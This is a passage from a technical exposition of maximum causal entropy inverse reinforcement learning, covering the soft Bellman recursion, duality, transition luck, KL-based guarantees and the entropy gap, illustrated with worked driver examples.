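The remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the action probabilities vary. The divergence of the transitions is then zero, and minimising the divergence from $q$ means maximising the entropy of the actions, each given what has happened before it:

$$H_c(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)\big].$$

This is the causal entropy. If the policy depends only on the current state, we can drop the earlier states and actions from the condition. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues posed the problem of maximising $H_c(\pi)$ over policies with $\mu(\pi) = \mu_E$, in an environment with known transition probabilities. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) described the problem more generally as estimating an unknown process (here, the demonstrator)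 from its interactions with a known one (the environment).

Two other entropies look similar but give different answers. One is the conditional entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. Driver B's causal entropy is 0.500 nats, but the conditional entropy is 0.382 nats because it also takes the score as known. A score of 1 means the driver took the shortcut, and with a score of 0 the odds are two to one that the driver took it. Conditioning on the future can only lower the uncertainty. Conditional entropy suits labelling the words of a finished sentence, where all the context is available from the start, but a driver who has not yet reached the barrier doesn't know the later states.

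The other candidate is the ordinary entropy of the whole trajectory. Gleave and Toyer split it into the causal entropy and the entropy of the state transitions, and point out that maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. With no features to match, maximising ordinary entropy gives each of the three trajectories a probability of 1/3, so the driver takes the shortcut two times in three only because its outcome is uncertain. If causal entropy is maximised instead, the driver takes the shortcut half the time.

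### The soft Bellman recursion

As in the case of certain outcomes, we attach a multiplier to each feature constraint. For fixed multipliers $\theta$, the policy has to maximise

$$H_c(\pi) + \theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big),$$

which is expected reward plus causal entropy, minus a constant. We can solve this backwards from the last step with the help of one identity. Let $U(a)$ be the values of the available actions, and define $V = \log\sum_a e^{U(a)}$ and $\pi^*(a) = e^{U(a)-V}$. Substituting $U(a) = V + \log\pi^*(a)$ shows that every distribution $\pi$ over the actions satisfies

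$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[U(a) - \log\pi(a)\big] = V - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The best achievable value is therefore $V$, and only $\pi^*$ achieves it. At the last step, $U$ is the reward of the action. One step earlier, it is the reward plus the average of $V$ over the possible next states. Continuing in this way gives

$$U_\theta(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s'),$$

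where $V_\theta(s)$ and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ follow from the action values as they do for a single choice. This is the soft Bellman recursion, which Ziebart and colleagues state as the first theorem of their 2010 paper. It has the form of the standard recursion for optimal control, with a logarithm of summed exponentials in place of the maximum over actions. Its solution is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1.

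For driver B, the state value is $\theta$ after a score and 0 otherwise. The risky action therefore has the value $\theta/2$ and the safe one 0, and the probability of taking the risk is

$$\frac{e^{\theta/2}}{1+e^{\theta/2}}.$$

The features match when this equals 0.8. That requires $e^{\theta/2} = 4$, so the weight is $2\log 4 = 2.77$. With this weight, the causal model recovers driver B exactly.

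The trajectory model has a similar recursion, but it uses $\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$ where the soft Bellman recursion uses the average of $V$. The trajectory model's term is never smaller than the average, and the gap widens as the values of the possible next states spread further apart. At the weight of 0.69, the shortcut is worth 0.405 by the trajectory model's formula and 0.347 by the average.

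The difference can be extreme. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from one in Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, in which a long path always leads to the goal, while a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a trap otherwise. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the trap −100, with no discounting and no further choices on the way. The shortcut's expected value is then −49.5, so a soft-optimal agent takes it with a probability of about $10^{-22}$. The trajectory model's formula gives the shortcut a value of 0.31 and a probability of one third. The trap hardly affects that value because the trajectory model gives falling into it almost no probability. An agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would average about −16. If discounting makes the longer path's later reward small enough, the trajectory model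 gives the shortcut a higher probability than the safe path, although the safe path still has the higher expected return.

### When the multipliers give the right answer

The multipliers solve the original problem only if that problem and its dual have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. Gleave and Toyer warn that the problem is not convex in general, while Ziebart and colleagues base their proof on its convexity. Both are correct because they refer to different variables.

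A feature expectation contains products of the separate probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, such as the probability of one action now times that of another later, so the problem is not convex in those probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues instead use one variable for each sequence of states and actions, equal to the product of all the action probabilities along it. The feature expectations are linear in these variables, and the causal entropy is concave.

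Strong duality then holds under two conditions. First, some policy must achieve the required feature expectations. This is automatic if they are the true averages of a demonstrator in the same environment, but it fails if the required average score at the barrier is 0.7, since no policy scores more than 0.5. Second, the solution must give every action a positive probability, which rules out a driver who always takes the shortcut. Ziebart and colleagues assume this condition for simplicity and note that small changes, such as allowing a tolerance in the matching, make the result hold in every case.

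Write $J(\theta)$ for the average of $V_\theta(s_1)$ over starting states, which is the highest expected reward plus causal entropy that any policy can reach under the weights $\theta$. The dual is

$$g(\theta) = J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E.$$

To find its gradient, we differentiate the recursion. The derivative of $V_\theta(s)$ is the average derivative of $U_\theta(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. The derivative of $U_\theta(s,a)$ is $\phi(s,a)$ plus the average derivative of $V_\theta$ at the next state. Unrolling this to the last step collects the features along the way, so the derivative of $J$ is $\mu(\pi_\theta)$ and

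$$\nabla g(\theta) = \mu(\pi_\theta) - \mu_E.$$

This is the second theorem of Ziebart and colleagues, up to sign. For each policy, expected reward plus entropy is linear in $\theta$. $J$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and any point where the dual's gradient is zero is a global minimum of the dual. For driver B the dual is $\log(1+e^{\theta/2}) - 0.4\,\theta$. Its slope is half the probability of taking the risk, minus 0.4.

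When outcomes are deterministic, the second derivative of the dual is the variance of the feature total, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with random outcomes it includes only the variance due to the agent's choices. Driver B's score has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.20 comes from the barrier and 0.04 from the choice of road, so the second derivative at the fitted weight is 0.04.

### Transition luck

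We still have to show that the feature-matching policy is the closest to a demonstrator whom no reward weights reproduce. When outcomes were deterministic, the proof used the exponential form of the trajectory probabilities, which arose because state values cancelled between consecutive steps.

Random outcomes disturb the cancellation. The action value now contains the average of $V_\theta$ over all states that might have followed, while the next step subtracts $V_\theta$ at the one that did follow. Each transition leaves a remainder,

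$$\delta_t = V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,V_\theta(s'),$$

which is positive when the environment has turned out better than expected. Add up these remainders, and for a random start add $V_\theta(s_1) - J(\theta)$. We call the total $L_\theta(\tau)$ the transition luck of the trajectory. The probability of a trajectory under the soft-optimal policy is then

$$p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) = q(\tau)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - J(\theta) - L_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

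At driver B's weight of 2.77, the value of the next state is 2.77 if the barrier is open and 0 if it is closed, with an average of 1.39. The luck is +1.39 or −1.39. Reward minus luck is 1.39 in both cases, so the two risky trajectories are equally probable, as they must be when the barrier is equally likely to be open or closed. The trajectory model makes the open barrier more probable because it lacks the luck term.

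Because of this term, soft-optimal policies are not strictly an exponential family over trajectories. In an exponential family with weights $\theta$, the logarithm of the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities is linear in $\theta$. In Driver B's case it is still linear, because the luck is proportional to the weight. We could restore the exponential form by giving every use of the shortcut a feature value of 0.5, whatever the barrier does.

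That no longer works when a choice follows the chance event. Suppose an open barrier leads to a junction where the driver chooses between a quiet street and a main road, and the only feature counts the quiet street. In all other cases the driver ends up on a main road without a choice. The value of the junction is $\log(1+e^\theta)$. Comparing the trajectory "risky, open, quiet" with "safe" gives

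$$\log\frac{p(\text{risky, open, quiet})}{p(\text{safe})} = \theta - \tfrac12\log(1+e^\theta) - \log 2,$$

which is not linear in $\theta$. The luck now depends on the weight through the later choice.

Given the state and the action, the environment draws the next state from $P$, whichever policy chose the action. The luck term $\delta_t$ therefore has mean zero under every policy in the same environment, including the soft-optimal policy, the demonstrator's policy, and policies that depend on the past.

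A distribution that alters the transition probabilities loses this property. In the trajectory model's fit to driver B, the risky action scores 0.5 more than expected with probability 0.4 and 0.5 less with probability 0.2. Luck therefore adds 0.1 to the model's average score, which is the difference between the 0.4 it matched and the 0.3 its policy averages on a real road.

### Suboptimality equals divergence

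We can now compute the forward KL from the demonstrator to any soft-optimal policy in the same environment. The demonstrator's trajectory probabilities contain the same factor $q(\tau)$ as the policy's, so it cancels from their ratio. The average log-probability of the demonstrator's own actions is minus the causal entropy $H_c(\pi_E)$. The average luck is zero. What remains is

$$D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}) = J(\theta) - \big[\theta\cdot\mu_E + H_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

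The square bracket is the demonstrator's expected reward plus causal entropy under the weights $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ is the highest value that this sum can take. The divergence is therefore the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the optimum. At a general temperature $\beta$ the same steps give the form that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove:

$$J^*_\beta(r) - J_\beta(r,\pi_E) = \beta\,D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\pi_r}).$$

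Here $J_\beta(r,\pi)$ is expected reward plus $\beta$ times causal entropy, $J^*_\beta(r)$ is its maximum over policies, and $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r$. The factor $\beta$ converts nats into units of reward.

At temperature 1, the right-hand side of the formula consists of the dual $g(\theta)$ and a term for the demonstrator's entropy, which does not depend on the weights. Minimising the forward KL is therefore the same problem as minimising the dual, and the solution is the policy whose features match the demonstrator's. This holds whether or not any weights reproduce the demonstrator, so the fitted policy is the projection, as it is when outcomes are certain.

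Maximising the likelihood is also equivalent. The average log-probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to the demonstrator's actions is $-g(\theta)$, and the transition probabilities add only a constant to the log-likelihood. With unlimited data, the likelihood is therefore highest where the features match. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state this for arbitrary classes of rewards, comparing the demonstrator's regularised value with the optimum instead of matching features. With finite data, the luck in the outcomes may not average to zero, so the two objectives can differ.

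A weight of 2.77 fits driver B perfectly, so an example of misspecification needs a different driver. Driver C crosses the railway line twice, on the way out and on the way back, and takes the risk with probability 0.8 on the way out. On the way back, the probability is 0.9 after a score and 0.4 otherwise. The feature counts the scores on both crossings. As with driver A, no weight on this feature can make the second choice depend on the first result, so every soft-optimal driver takes the risk with the same probability $p$ on each crossing.

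Driver C takes

$$0.8 + 0.4\cdot 0.9 + 0.6\cdot 0.4 = 1.4$$

risks on average, for an average score of 0.7. Matching this requires $p = 0.7$, which corresponds to a weight of $2\log(7/3) = 1.69$. The optimal value under this weight is $J = 2\log(1+7/3) = 2.408$. Driver C reaches an expected reward of 1.186 and a causal entropy of 1.034, together 2.220. The shortfall is 0.187 up to rounding, and it is the smallest forward KL from driver C that any weight achieves. At temperature 2 the best-fitting weight would be 3.39 and the shortfall would double in units of reward, but the policy and the divergence would stay the same.

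The divergence is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes the divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the fitted ones, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches at that step. Driver C's first crossing contributes 0.026 nats and the second 0.162. The barrier contributes nothing, since both drivers face the same one.

### The Pythagorean identity for policies

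The formula for the divergence holds for any policy $\pi$ in the environment, with $\mu(\pi)$ and $H_c(\pi)$ in place of the demonstrator's values. Let $\pi$ be any member of the feature-matching set, and let $\theta^*$ be the best-fitting weights. Writing the formula once for arbitrary weights $\theta$ and once for $\theta^*$, and subtracting, gives

$$D(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}) - D(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}) = J(\theta) - J(\theta^*) - (\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\mu_E.$$

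The entropy of $\pi$ has dropped out, so the right-hand side is the same for every policy in the feature-matching set. The fitted policy $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is one of them. If we put it in for $\pi$, the second divergence on the left is zero, so the right-hand side must equal $D(p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta})$. Hence

$$D(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}) = D(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}) + D(p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}).$$

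This is the Pythagorean identity for policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the last term differently. The right-hand side of the subtraction is the height of the convex function $J$ at $\theta$ above its tangent at $\theta^*$ (a Bregman divergence), and they show that this height equals the KL divergence between the two soft-optimal policies.

For driver C and a driver who tosses a coin before each crossing, which is the soft-optimal policy for a weight of zero, the identity reads

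$$0.352 = 0.187 + 0.165.$$

As before, the fitted policy is also the member of the feature-matching set nearest to the soft-optimal policy with zero weights, which here has the highest causal entropy of all policies. The divergence from a policy $\pi$ to this zero-weight policy is $J(0) - H_c(\pi)$, so the nearest member of the set is the one with the highest causal entropy. The identity also shows that the projection is unique as a distribution over trajectories, although different weights can produce that distribution. If another soft-optimal policy matched the features, substituting it for both $\pi$ and $\pi_\theta$ would make the left-hand side zero, so its divergence from the projection would also be zero.

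The identity holds only if $\pi$ is a behaviour that is possible in the environment. It fails for the trajectory model's distribution for driver B, which has probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and matches the average score of 0.4 but gets the barrier wrong. The divergence of this distribution from the coin-tosser's is 0.054 nats, but the two terms that should add up to it, 0.139 and 0.193, make 0.331. The excess of 0.277 is the average luck of 0.1 times the weight of 2.77.

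### Discounting

Many applications give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For the theory to still hold, the entropy at each step must be multiplied by the same factor, and Gleave and Toyer define discounted causal entropy this way. The only change to the soft Bellman recursion is that the average value of the next state is multiplied by $\gamma$.

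The identity for a single choice then tells us what the fit minimises. Apply it to the demonstrator's choice at each step, multiply by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and add up. The state values cancel from one step to the next, and the demonstrator's shortfall from the discounted optimum comes out as

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[D\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

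This is the forward KL with less weight on later steps. If the demonstrator's actions depend on earlier events, its action probabilities here are conditioned on the history. The KL's gradient is the difference between the policy's discounted feature expectations and the demonstrator's, so the fit matches the discounted expectations but generally no longer matches the undiscounted ones.

Driver C shows the effect. The average probability of taking the risk is 0.8 on the way out and 0.6 on the way back. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second crossing counts half as much as the first, and the fitted probability is

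$$\frac{0.8 + 0.5\cdot 0.6}{1 + 0.5} = 0.733$$

instead of 0.7. The fitted driver takes 1.47 risks on average, compared with driver C's 1.4. The discounted divergence falls from 0.107 to 0.103, while the ordinary one rises from 0.187 to 0.193. A discount factor of 0.5 is severe, but a mild one has a large effect over a long task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mismatch at step 301 counts about a twentieth as much as the same mismatch at the start.

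Gleave and Toyer define a corresponding "discounted likelihood" by raising the probability of each action to the power $\gamma^{t-1}$ and multiplying along the trajectory. It has the right gradient, but it is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over the trajectories.

A more natural reading treats discounting as a random end to the task. Suppose the trip ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The probability of reaching the choice at step $t$ is then multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, and the ordinary forward KL between the shortened trips equals the discounted sum above. Discounted fitting is therefore the undiscounted method applied to an environment with one more source of chance. The luck term returns even when every action has only one possible outcome, because a driver whose trip continues has been lucky if the rest of the trip has positive value.

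Tasks without an end need the discount. If two policies differ in situations that recur for ever, the KL divergence between their trajectories is infinite, so it can't be used to compare fits. The discounted sum of per-step divergences stays finite as long as the divergence at each step is bounded. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the recursion also has exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it from any starting values. The discount must be the same throughout, because an analyst who computes policies with the discounted recursion but matches undiscounted feature totals will in general minimise neither the discounted nor the undiscounted divergence.

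## What the fitted policy keeps of the demonstrator

The projection is the soft-optimal policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. Several guarantees follow from this equality, even if the demonstrator is outside the model family. They assume unlimited data and finite weights.

### Feature expectations and expected reward

Abbeel and Ng's argument for feature matching applies directly. Under any reward $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ in the span, the fitted policy has the same expected total as the demonstrator:

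$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*}}\Big[\sum_t w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\theta^*}) = w\cdot\mu_E.$$

The weights $w$ can take any values, including ones far from the fitted $\theta^*$. If a quiet stretch is worth 5, driver A and the fitted policy both average a reward of 7 per trip, and if it is worth −3, both average −4.2.

The fit also keeps the demonstrator's averages for some quantities that are not features. Every trip in the road example has two stretches, so the number of main-road stretches is 2 minus the number of quiet ones, and the fit keeps its average of 0.6. At the railway crossings, where the only feature counts the scores, a risk scores 0.5 on average under every policy, so the fit keeps driver C's average of 1.4 risks. In general, the fit keeps a quantity's average if, under every policy in the environment, that average equals the same weighted sum of the feature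 expectations plus the same constant.

Feature expectations are totals over a trajectory, so the fitted policy can match them without matching the demonstrator at every step. Driver C takes the risk with probability 0.8 on the way out and 0.6 on the way back, while the fitted driver takes it with probability 0.7 both times. An analyst who needs both of C's probabilities can treat the scores on the two crossings as separate features, and the fit will then reproduce 0.8 and 0.6.

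### Average surprise

The fitted policy's average surprise at the demonstrator's actions equals the fitted policy's own causal entropy. For certain outcomes this followed from the exponential form of the probabilities. With random outcomes, we take the formula for the probability of a trajectory, remove the environment's factor $q(\tau)$ and get the surprise at the actions alone:

$$-\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) = J(\theta) + L_\theta(\tau) - \theta\cdot\phi(\tau).$$

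The transition luck $L_\theta$ averages zero under every policy in the environment. The average surprise at any policy in the feature-matching set is therefore $J(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E$, the same number for all of them. At the best-fitting weights, one of these policies is the fitted policy itself, and a policy's average surprise at its own actions is its causal entropy. So for every $\pi$ in the feature-matching set,

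$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] = H_c(\pi_{\theta^*}).$$

For driver A, the fitted policy's surprise is 0.713 nats at QQ, 1.561 at QM or MQ and 2.408 at MM. Each main-road stretch adds 0.847, the fitted weight. With driver A's route frequencies, the average is

$$0.6(0.713) + 0.2(1.561) + 0.2(2.408) = 1.222,$$

which is the entropy of the fitted policy. Driver A's own entropy of 1.089 is the lowest average surprise that any predictor of this driver can reach.

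Like the feature match, this equality is between totals. The fitted policy for driver C has an entropy of 0.611 nats at each crossing, while the average surprise of driver C's choices under that policy is 0.526 nats on the way out and 0.696 on the way back. Over the two crossings, both add up to 1.222 nats.

The entropy of a fitted policy is thus a correct forecast of its average surprise on the demonstrator's trips, and an analyst can compute it without any new trips. With enough data, the two numbers agree for every choice of features, so comparing them on fresh trips cannot test the model or show that the features were well chosen.

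### The smallest worst-case loss

Suppose an analyst knows the environment and the demonstrator's feature expectations but nothing else. The demonstrator could then be any behaviour in the feature-matching set. A predictor is any rule that gives probabilities to the next action, given what has happened so far. Its log loss on a behaviour is its average surprise at it, and its worst-case log loss is the highest value over the feature-matching set. Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2010 that the policy with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss of all predictors. (The formula in their theorem lacks the minus sign that turns a log-probability into a loss.)

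They were extending a result for ordinary entropy from Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, who trace the idea back to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979. The proof takes two steps:

1. The fitted policy has the same log loss, $H_c(\pi_{\theta^*})$, on every behaviour in the feature-matching set, as we have just seen. Its worst-case loss is therefore also $H_c(\pi_{\theta^*})$.
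2. Take any other predictor $\rho$ and let the demonstrator be the fitted policy itself, which belongs to the set. The log loss of $\rho$ is then $H_c(\pi_{\theta^*}) + D(p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}\,\|\,p_\rho)$. This is higher than $H_c(\pi_{\theta^*})$ unless $\rho$ produces the same trajectory distribution.

Every soft-optimal policy has a constant loss across the whole set, because its surprise is linear in the features apart from the luck. A predictor that tosses a fair coin before each stretch has a log loss of 1.386 nats on every possible driver. The fitted policy differs in having the lowest of these constant losses.

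In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart (2013) derive the entropy objective from the problem of finding the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possible behaviours. They use duality to exchange the minimum over predictors and the maximum over behaviours, so the predictor is chosen for a known behaviour. The best prediction is then the behaviour itself, and its loss is the causal entropy, so the problem becomes maximising causal entropy over the set. They study the reverse of the present problem, with a known policy and an unknown environment, but the same argument applies here.

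Log loss is also a code length, because a predictor that gives a trip probability $p$ corresponds to a code that records the trip in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The best code for a driver known only to average 1.4 quiet stretches uses 1.76 bits per trip, compared with 2 bits for writing down each stretch separately.

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning, states the guarantee in terms of forecasting: no other approach that uses the same information about the features can ensure a smaller predictive loss. Another predictor may well do better on the actual demonstrator, though it can't ensure this. One example is the fit whose base is a driver who tends to stay on the same kind of road, with probability 0.8. It uses the same feature and the same average of 1.4, plus a guess about habits.

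| Behaviour, each with 1.4 quiet stretches | Log loss of the fitted policy | Log loss of the fit with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1.222 | 1.090 |
| QQ with probability 0.7, MM with 0.3 | 1.222 | 0.813 |
| QQ with probability 0.4, QM with 0.6 | 1.222 | 1.645 |
| The fitted policy itself | 1.222 | 1.395 |

The guess improves the predictions for driver A and for the driver who never changes roads, but makes them much worse for the driver who changes on six trips out of ten. An analyst who has good reason to expect a habit should use the second predictor, and the theorem is no reason not to. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to choose predictions by their worst case. They warn that all minimax methods have problems, and that maximum entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

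The guarantee also depends on which averages define the set. Chen and Ziebart note that constraints that are too loose give poor predictions, while too many constraints lead to overfitting when data are limited. Shrinking the feature-matching set can't raise the worst-case loss, because it can't raise the maximum entropy over the set.

### Other losses and other entropies

A different measure of prediction error can call for a different prediction. Suppose the analyst must name one route before each trip and is scored by how often the guess is right. Every driver with an average of 1.4 quiet stretches takes QQ on at least 40% of trips, so always naming QQ is right at least that often. No other rule can guarantee more, because the driver might take QQ with probability 0.4 and QM and MQ with probability 0.3 each. Guesses drawn at random from the fitted policy are right on 32% of trips in the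 worst case.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) treats the general problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy to minimise a loss, and an adversary chooses a demonstrator to maximise it, among those that match the recorded feature expectations. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the case with log loss. For other losses, the adversary's choice maximises a different kind of entropy, which depends on the loss.

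Under log loss the learner and the adversary choose the same policy, so the most robust predictor also matches the features. Grünwald and Dawid stress that they do not impose this match. The predictor may choose any distribution, and the best one turns out to match the features. In the guessing game the two policies differ. The adversary's driver averages 1.4 quiet stretches, but the rule "always QQ" averages 2. A policy built to be robust under another loss therefore need not earn the demonstrator's expected reward.

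The worst-case guarantee requires causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues point out that it fails for methods that maximise the joint or conditional entropy and then average over future states. Driver B, who takes the shortcut with probability 0.8, is a simple example. Only one policy in that environment scores 0.4 on average, so driver B's is the only policy in the feature-matching set. The causal fit has a log loss of 0.500 nats on driver B. The policy from the trajectory model takes the shortcut with probability 0.6 and has a log loss of 0.592 nats.

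They also compared the two models on simulated agents that chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves sometimes fail. To generate each action, they drew a planning horizon at random and chose an action that was optimal for it, so the agents' randomness was not soft-optimal. They used six settings with three agents each, trained both models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the actions better. The theorem bounds the loss on the worst behaviour in the set but implies little about how two models compare on one particular agent, so this result is useful evidence that the theorem doesn't provide.

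### Quantities outside the span

Averages outside the span can change, but the forward KL limits how far. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for single trajectories. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_E, p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\pi_{\theta^*}})}.$$

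If the largest and smallest values of a quantity $f(\tau)$ over trajectories differ by $R$, its average under the fitted policy differs from its average under the demonstrator by at most $R$ times the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions.

For driver A the bound is $\sqrt{0.133/2} = 0.258$. The actual distance is

$$\tfrac12(0.11 + 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.11) = 0.22.$$

This difference is in the probability that a trip stays on a single kind of road, which is 0.8 for driver A and 0.58 under the fitted policy. If driver A's true reward falls by 1 unit with each change in the kind of road, the expected penalty is 0.2 for driver A and 0.42 for the fitted policy.

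We can often tighten the bound by using the averages that the fit preserves. Subtracting a weighted sum of the features from $f$ doesn't change the difference between the two averages, so $R$ only has to cover the range of the remainder. For the probability of QQ, $f$ is 1 for QQ and 0 for the other routes, with a range of 1. Subtracting half the number of quiet stretches gives 0 for QQ and MM and −0.5 for QM and MQ, with a range of 0.5. The probability of QQ can therefore differ by at most 0.129, and the actual difference is 0.11. For a reward slightly outside the span, only its distance from the nearest weighted sum of features enters the bound.

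Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish the same two cases for a reward that the analyst learns only after the fit. If the reward belongs to the assumed class, they bound the difference in expected reward without comparing the full trajectory distributions. Otherwise, they need a bound on the divergence between those distributions.

Pinsker's inequality requires a value for the divergence, which can't be computed from the feature expectations alone. The divergence is the fitted policy's entropy minus the demonstrator's, and two demonstrators with the same feature expectations can have very different entropies. Without an estimate of the demonstrator's entropy, we know only that it isn't negative. For driver A, the divergence is then at most 1.222 nats, which gives a weak upper bound of 0.78 on the total variation distance.

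The bound also weakens for long tasks, because divergences add up. If one trajectory consists of sixteen independent trips by driver A, the divergence is 2.13 nats and Pinsker's bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, still gives 0.94. For a quantity that adds up over the trips, bounding each trip separately works better. The average number of road changes in sixteen trips can then differ by at most 4.1, and the actual difference is 3.5.

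### The policy that maximises the fitted reward

All these guarantees apply to the fitted policy, which chooses its actions at random. Engineers often want only the reward, and use it to compute a policy that maximises it. Bashiri and colleagues mention this use of the weights, in which a standard solver returns a deterministic policy. The guarantees need not hold for this second policy, because its properties differ from those of the fitted one.

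Driver A's fitted weight is positive, so the reward-maximising policy always drives QQ. It averages 2 quiet stretches, while driver A and the fitted policy average 1.4. As a predictor it has infinite log loss, since it gives zero probability to 40% of driver A's trips. It improves on driver A's driving if driver A wants quiet streets and takes the main road by mistake, but not if driver A has errands there. We can't tell which is true from the number of quiet stretches.

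In an experiment with a simulated helicopter, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller to produce five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each. The simulator was linear with random disturbances, and the cost was quadratic in the state and the action. From the demonstrations they learned one cost function by maximum causal entropy and another by maximum margin planning. Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning describes maximum margin planning as optimising agreement with the teacher's trajectory, whether or not the teacher cares about any reward. Ziebart and colleagues then computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function and measured its average cost under the original cost function.

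The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to the noise, since no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the features of the demonstrations. The controller from maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations. They also claim that, because the cost is quadratic, this controller is always at least as good as the demonstrator under the original, unknown cost.

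The matching of features alone does not imply this claim, since it concerns the random policy. But the claim is correct under suitable assumptions, and the proof is short. With a quadratic cost and linear dynamics, the values of the actions are quadratic in the action. The fitted policy is therefore a normal distribution centred on the action that the optimal controller for the learned cost would take:

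$$a_t = -K_t s_t + \eta_t,$$

where $K_t$ is the controller's gain matrix and $\eta_t$ is noise with mean zero. Removing $\eta_t$ turns the fitted policy into the optimal controller. Because the dynamics are linear, we can split the state into the part $\bar s_t$ that would have occurred without this noise and a remainder $n_t$ that the noise has caused. The remainder has mean zero and is independent of $\bar s_t$, so for a true state cost $s^\top Q s$,

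$$\mathbb{E}[s_t^\top Q s_t] = \mathbb{E}[\bar s_t^\top Q \bar s_t] + \mathbb{E}[n_t^\top Q n_t].$$

The last term is the cost added by the noise, and it cannot be negative if $Q$ never gives a negative cost. The cost of the actions splits the same way, so removing the noise never raises the true cost. Since the fitted policy has the same true cost as the demonstrator, its noise-free version has a true cost no higher than the demonstrator's. This holds even if the demonstrator is not soft-optimal.

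The proof assumes that the true cost is quadratic, never negative, and made up entirely of squares and products whose averages the fit has matched. With five demonstrations, the fit matches the averages in the recordings, which may differ from the demonstrator's true averages.

A cost with the wrong target is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a pilot chooses a position $x$ in a single step, the true cost is $(x-1)^2$, and the pilot's choices have mean 1 and variance 0.04. If $x^2$ is the only feature, its average is 1.04, and the highest-entropy distribution with that average is a normal distribution centred on zero. The controller for the learned cost therefore always chooses $x = 0$, which has a true cost of 1, compared with the pilot's average of 0.04. The guarantee fails because the true cost contains a term in $x$, which lies outside the span of the features.

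The claim also doesn't extend to choices between separate alternatives, even when the true reward lies in the span. Suppose each quiet stretch is worth 1, but a badly informed driver takes the quiet street with probability only 0.4 at each of the two choices in a trip. The fitted weight is $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. The fitted policy earns 0.8 per trip, as the driver does, while the policy that maximises the fitted reward always takes the main road and earns nothing. Removing the noise from a steering command leaves the average command, but two streets have no average, so maximising the fitted reward selects the street the driver took more often.

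## What the fitted policy loses

Driver A and the fitted policy have the same average for every weighted sum of the features, but the divergence between them is still 0.133 nats. A simple formula gives this divergence for any demonstrator. The divergence splits into a part that better features would remove and a part that no reward on the recorded states can reduce.

### The entropy gap

A perfect predictor of the demonstrator has an average surprise of $H_c(\pi_E)$, the demonstrator's causal entropy given everything the analyst has recorded before each action. The fitted policy's average surprise at the same actions is its own causal entropy. The forward KL is the difference between the two:

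$$D(p_E\,\|\,p_{\pi_{\theta^*}}) = H_c(\pi_{\theta^*}) - H_c(\pi_E).$$

We call this the entropy gap. It extends the calculation for driver A, $1.222 - 1.089 = 0.133$, to random outcomes and to demonstrators who remember earlier events. More demonstrations do not close it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove finite-data bounds under misspecification, but those bounds apply only to the excess over this minimum.

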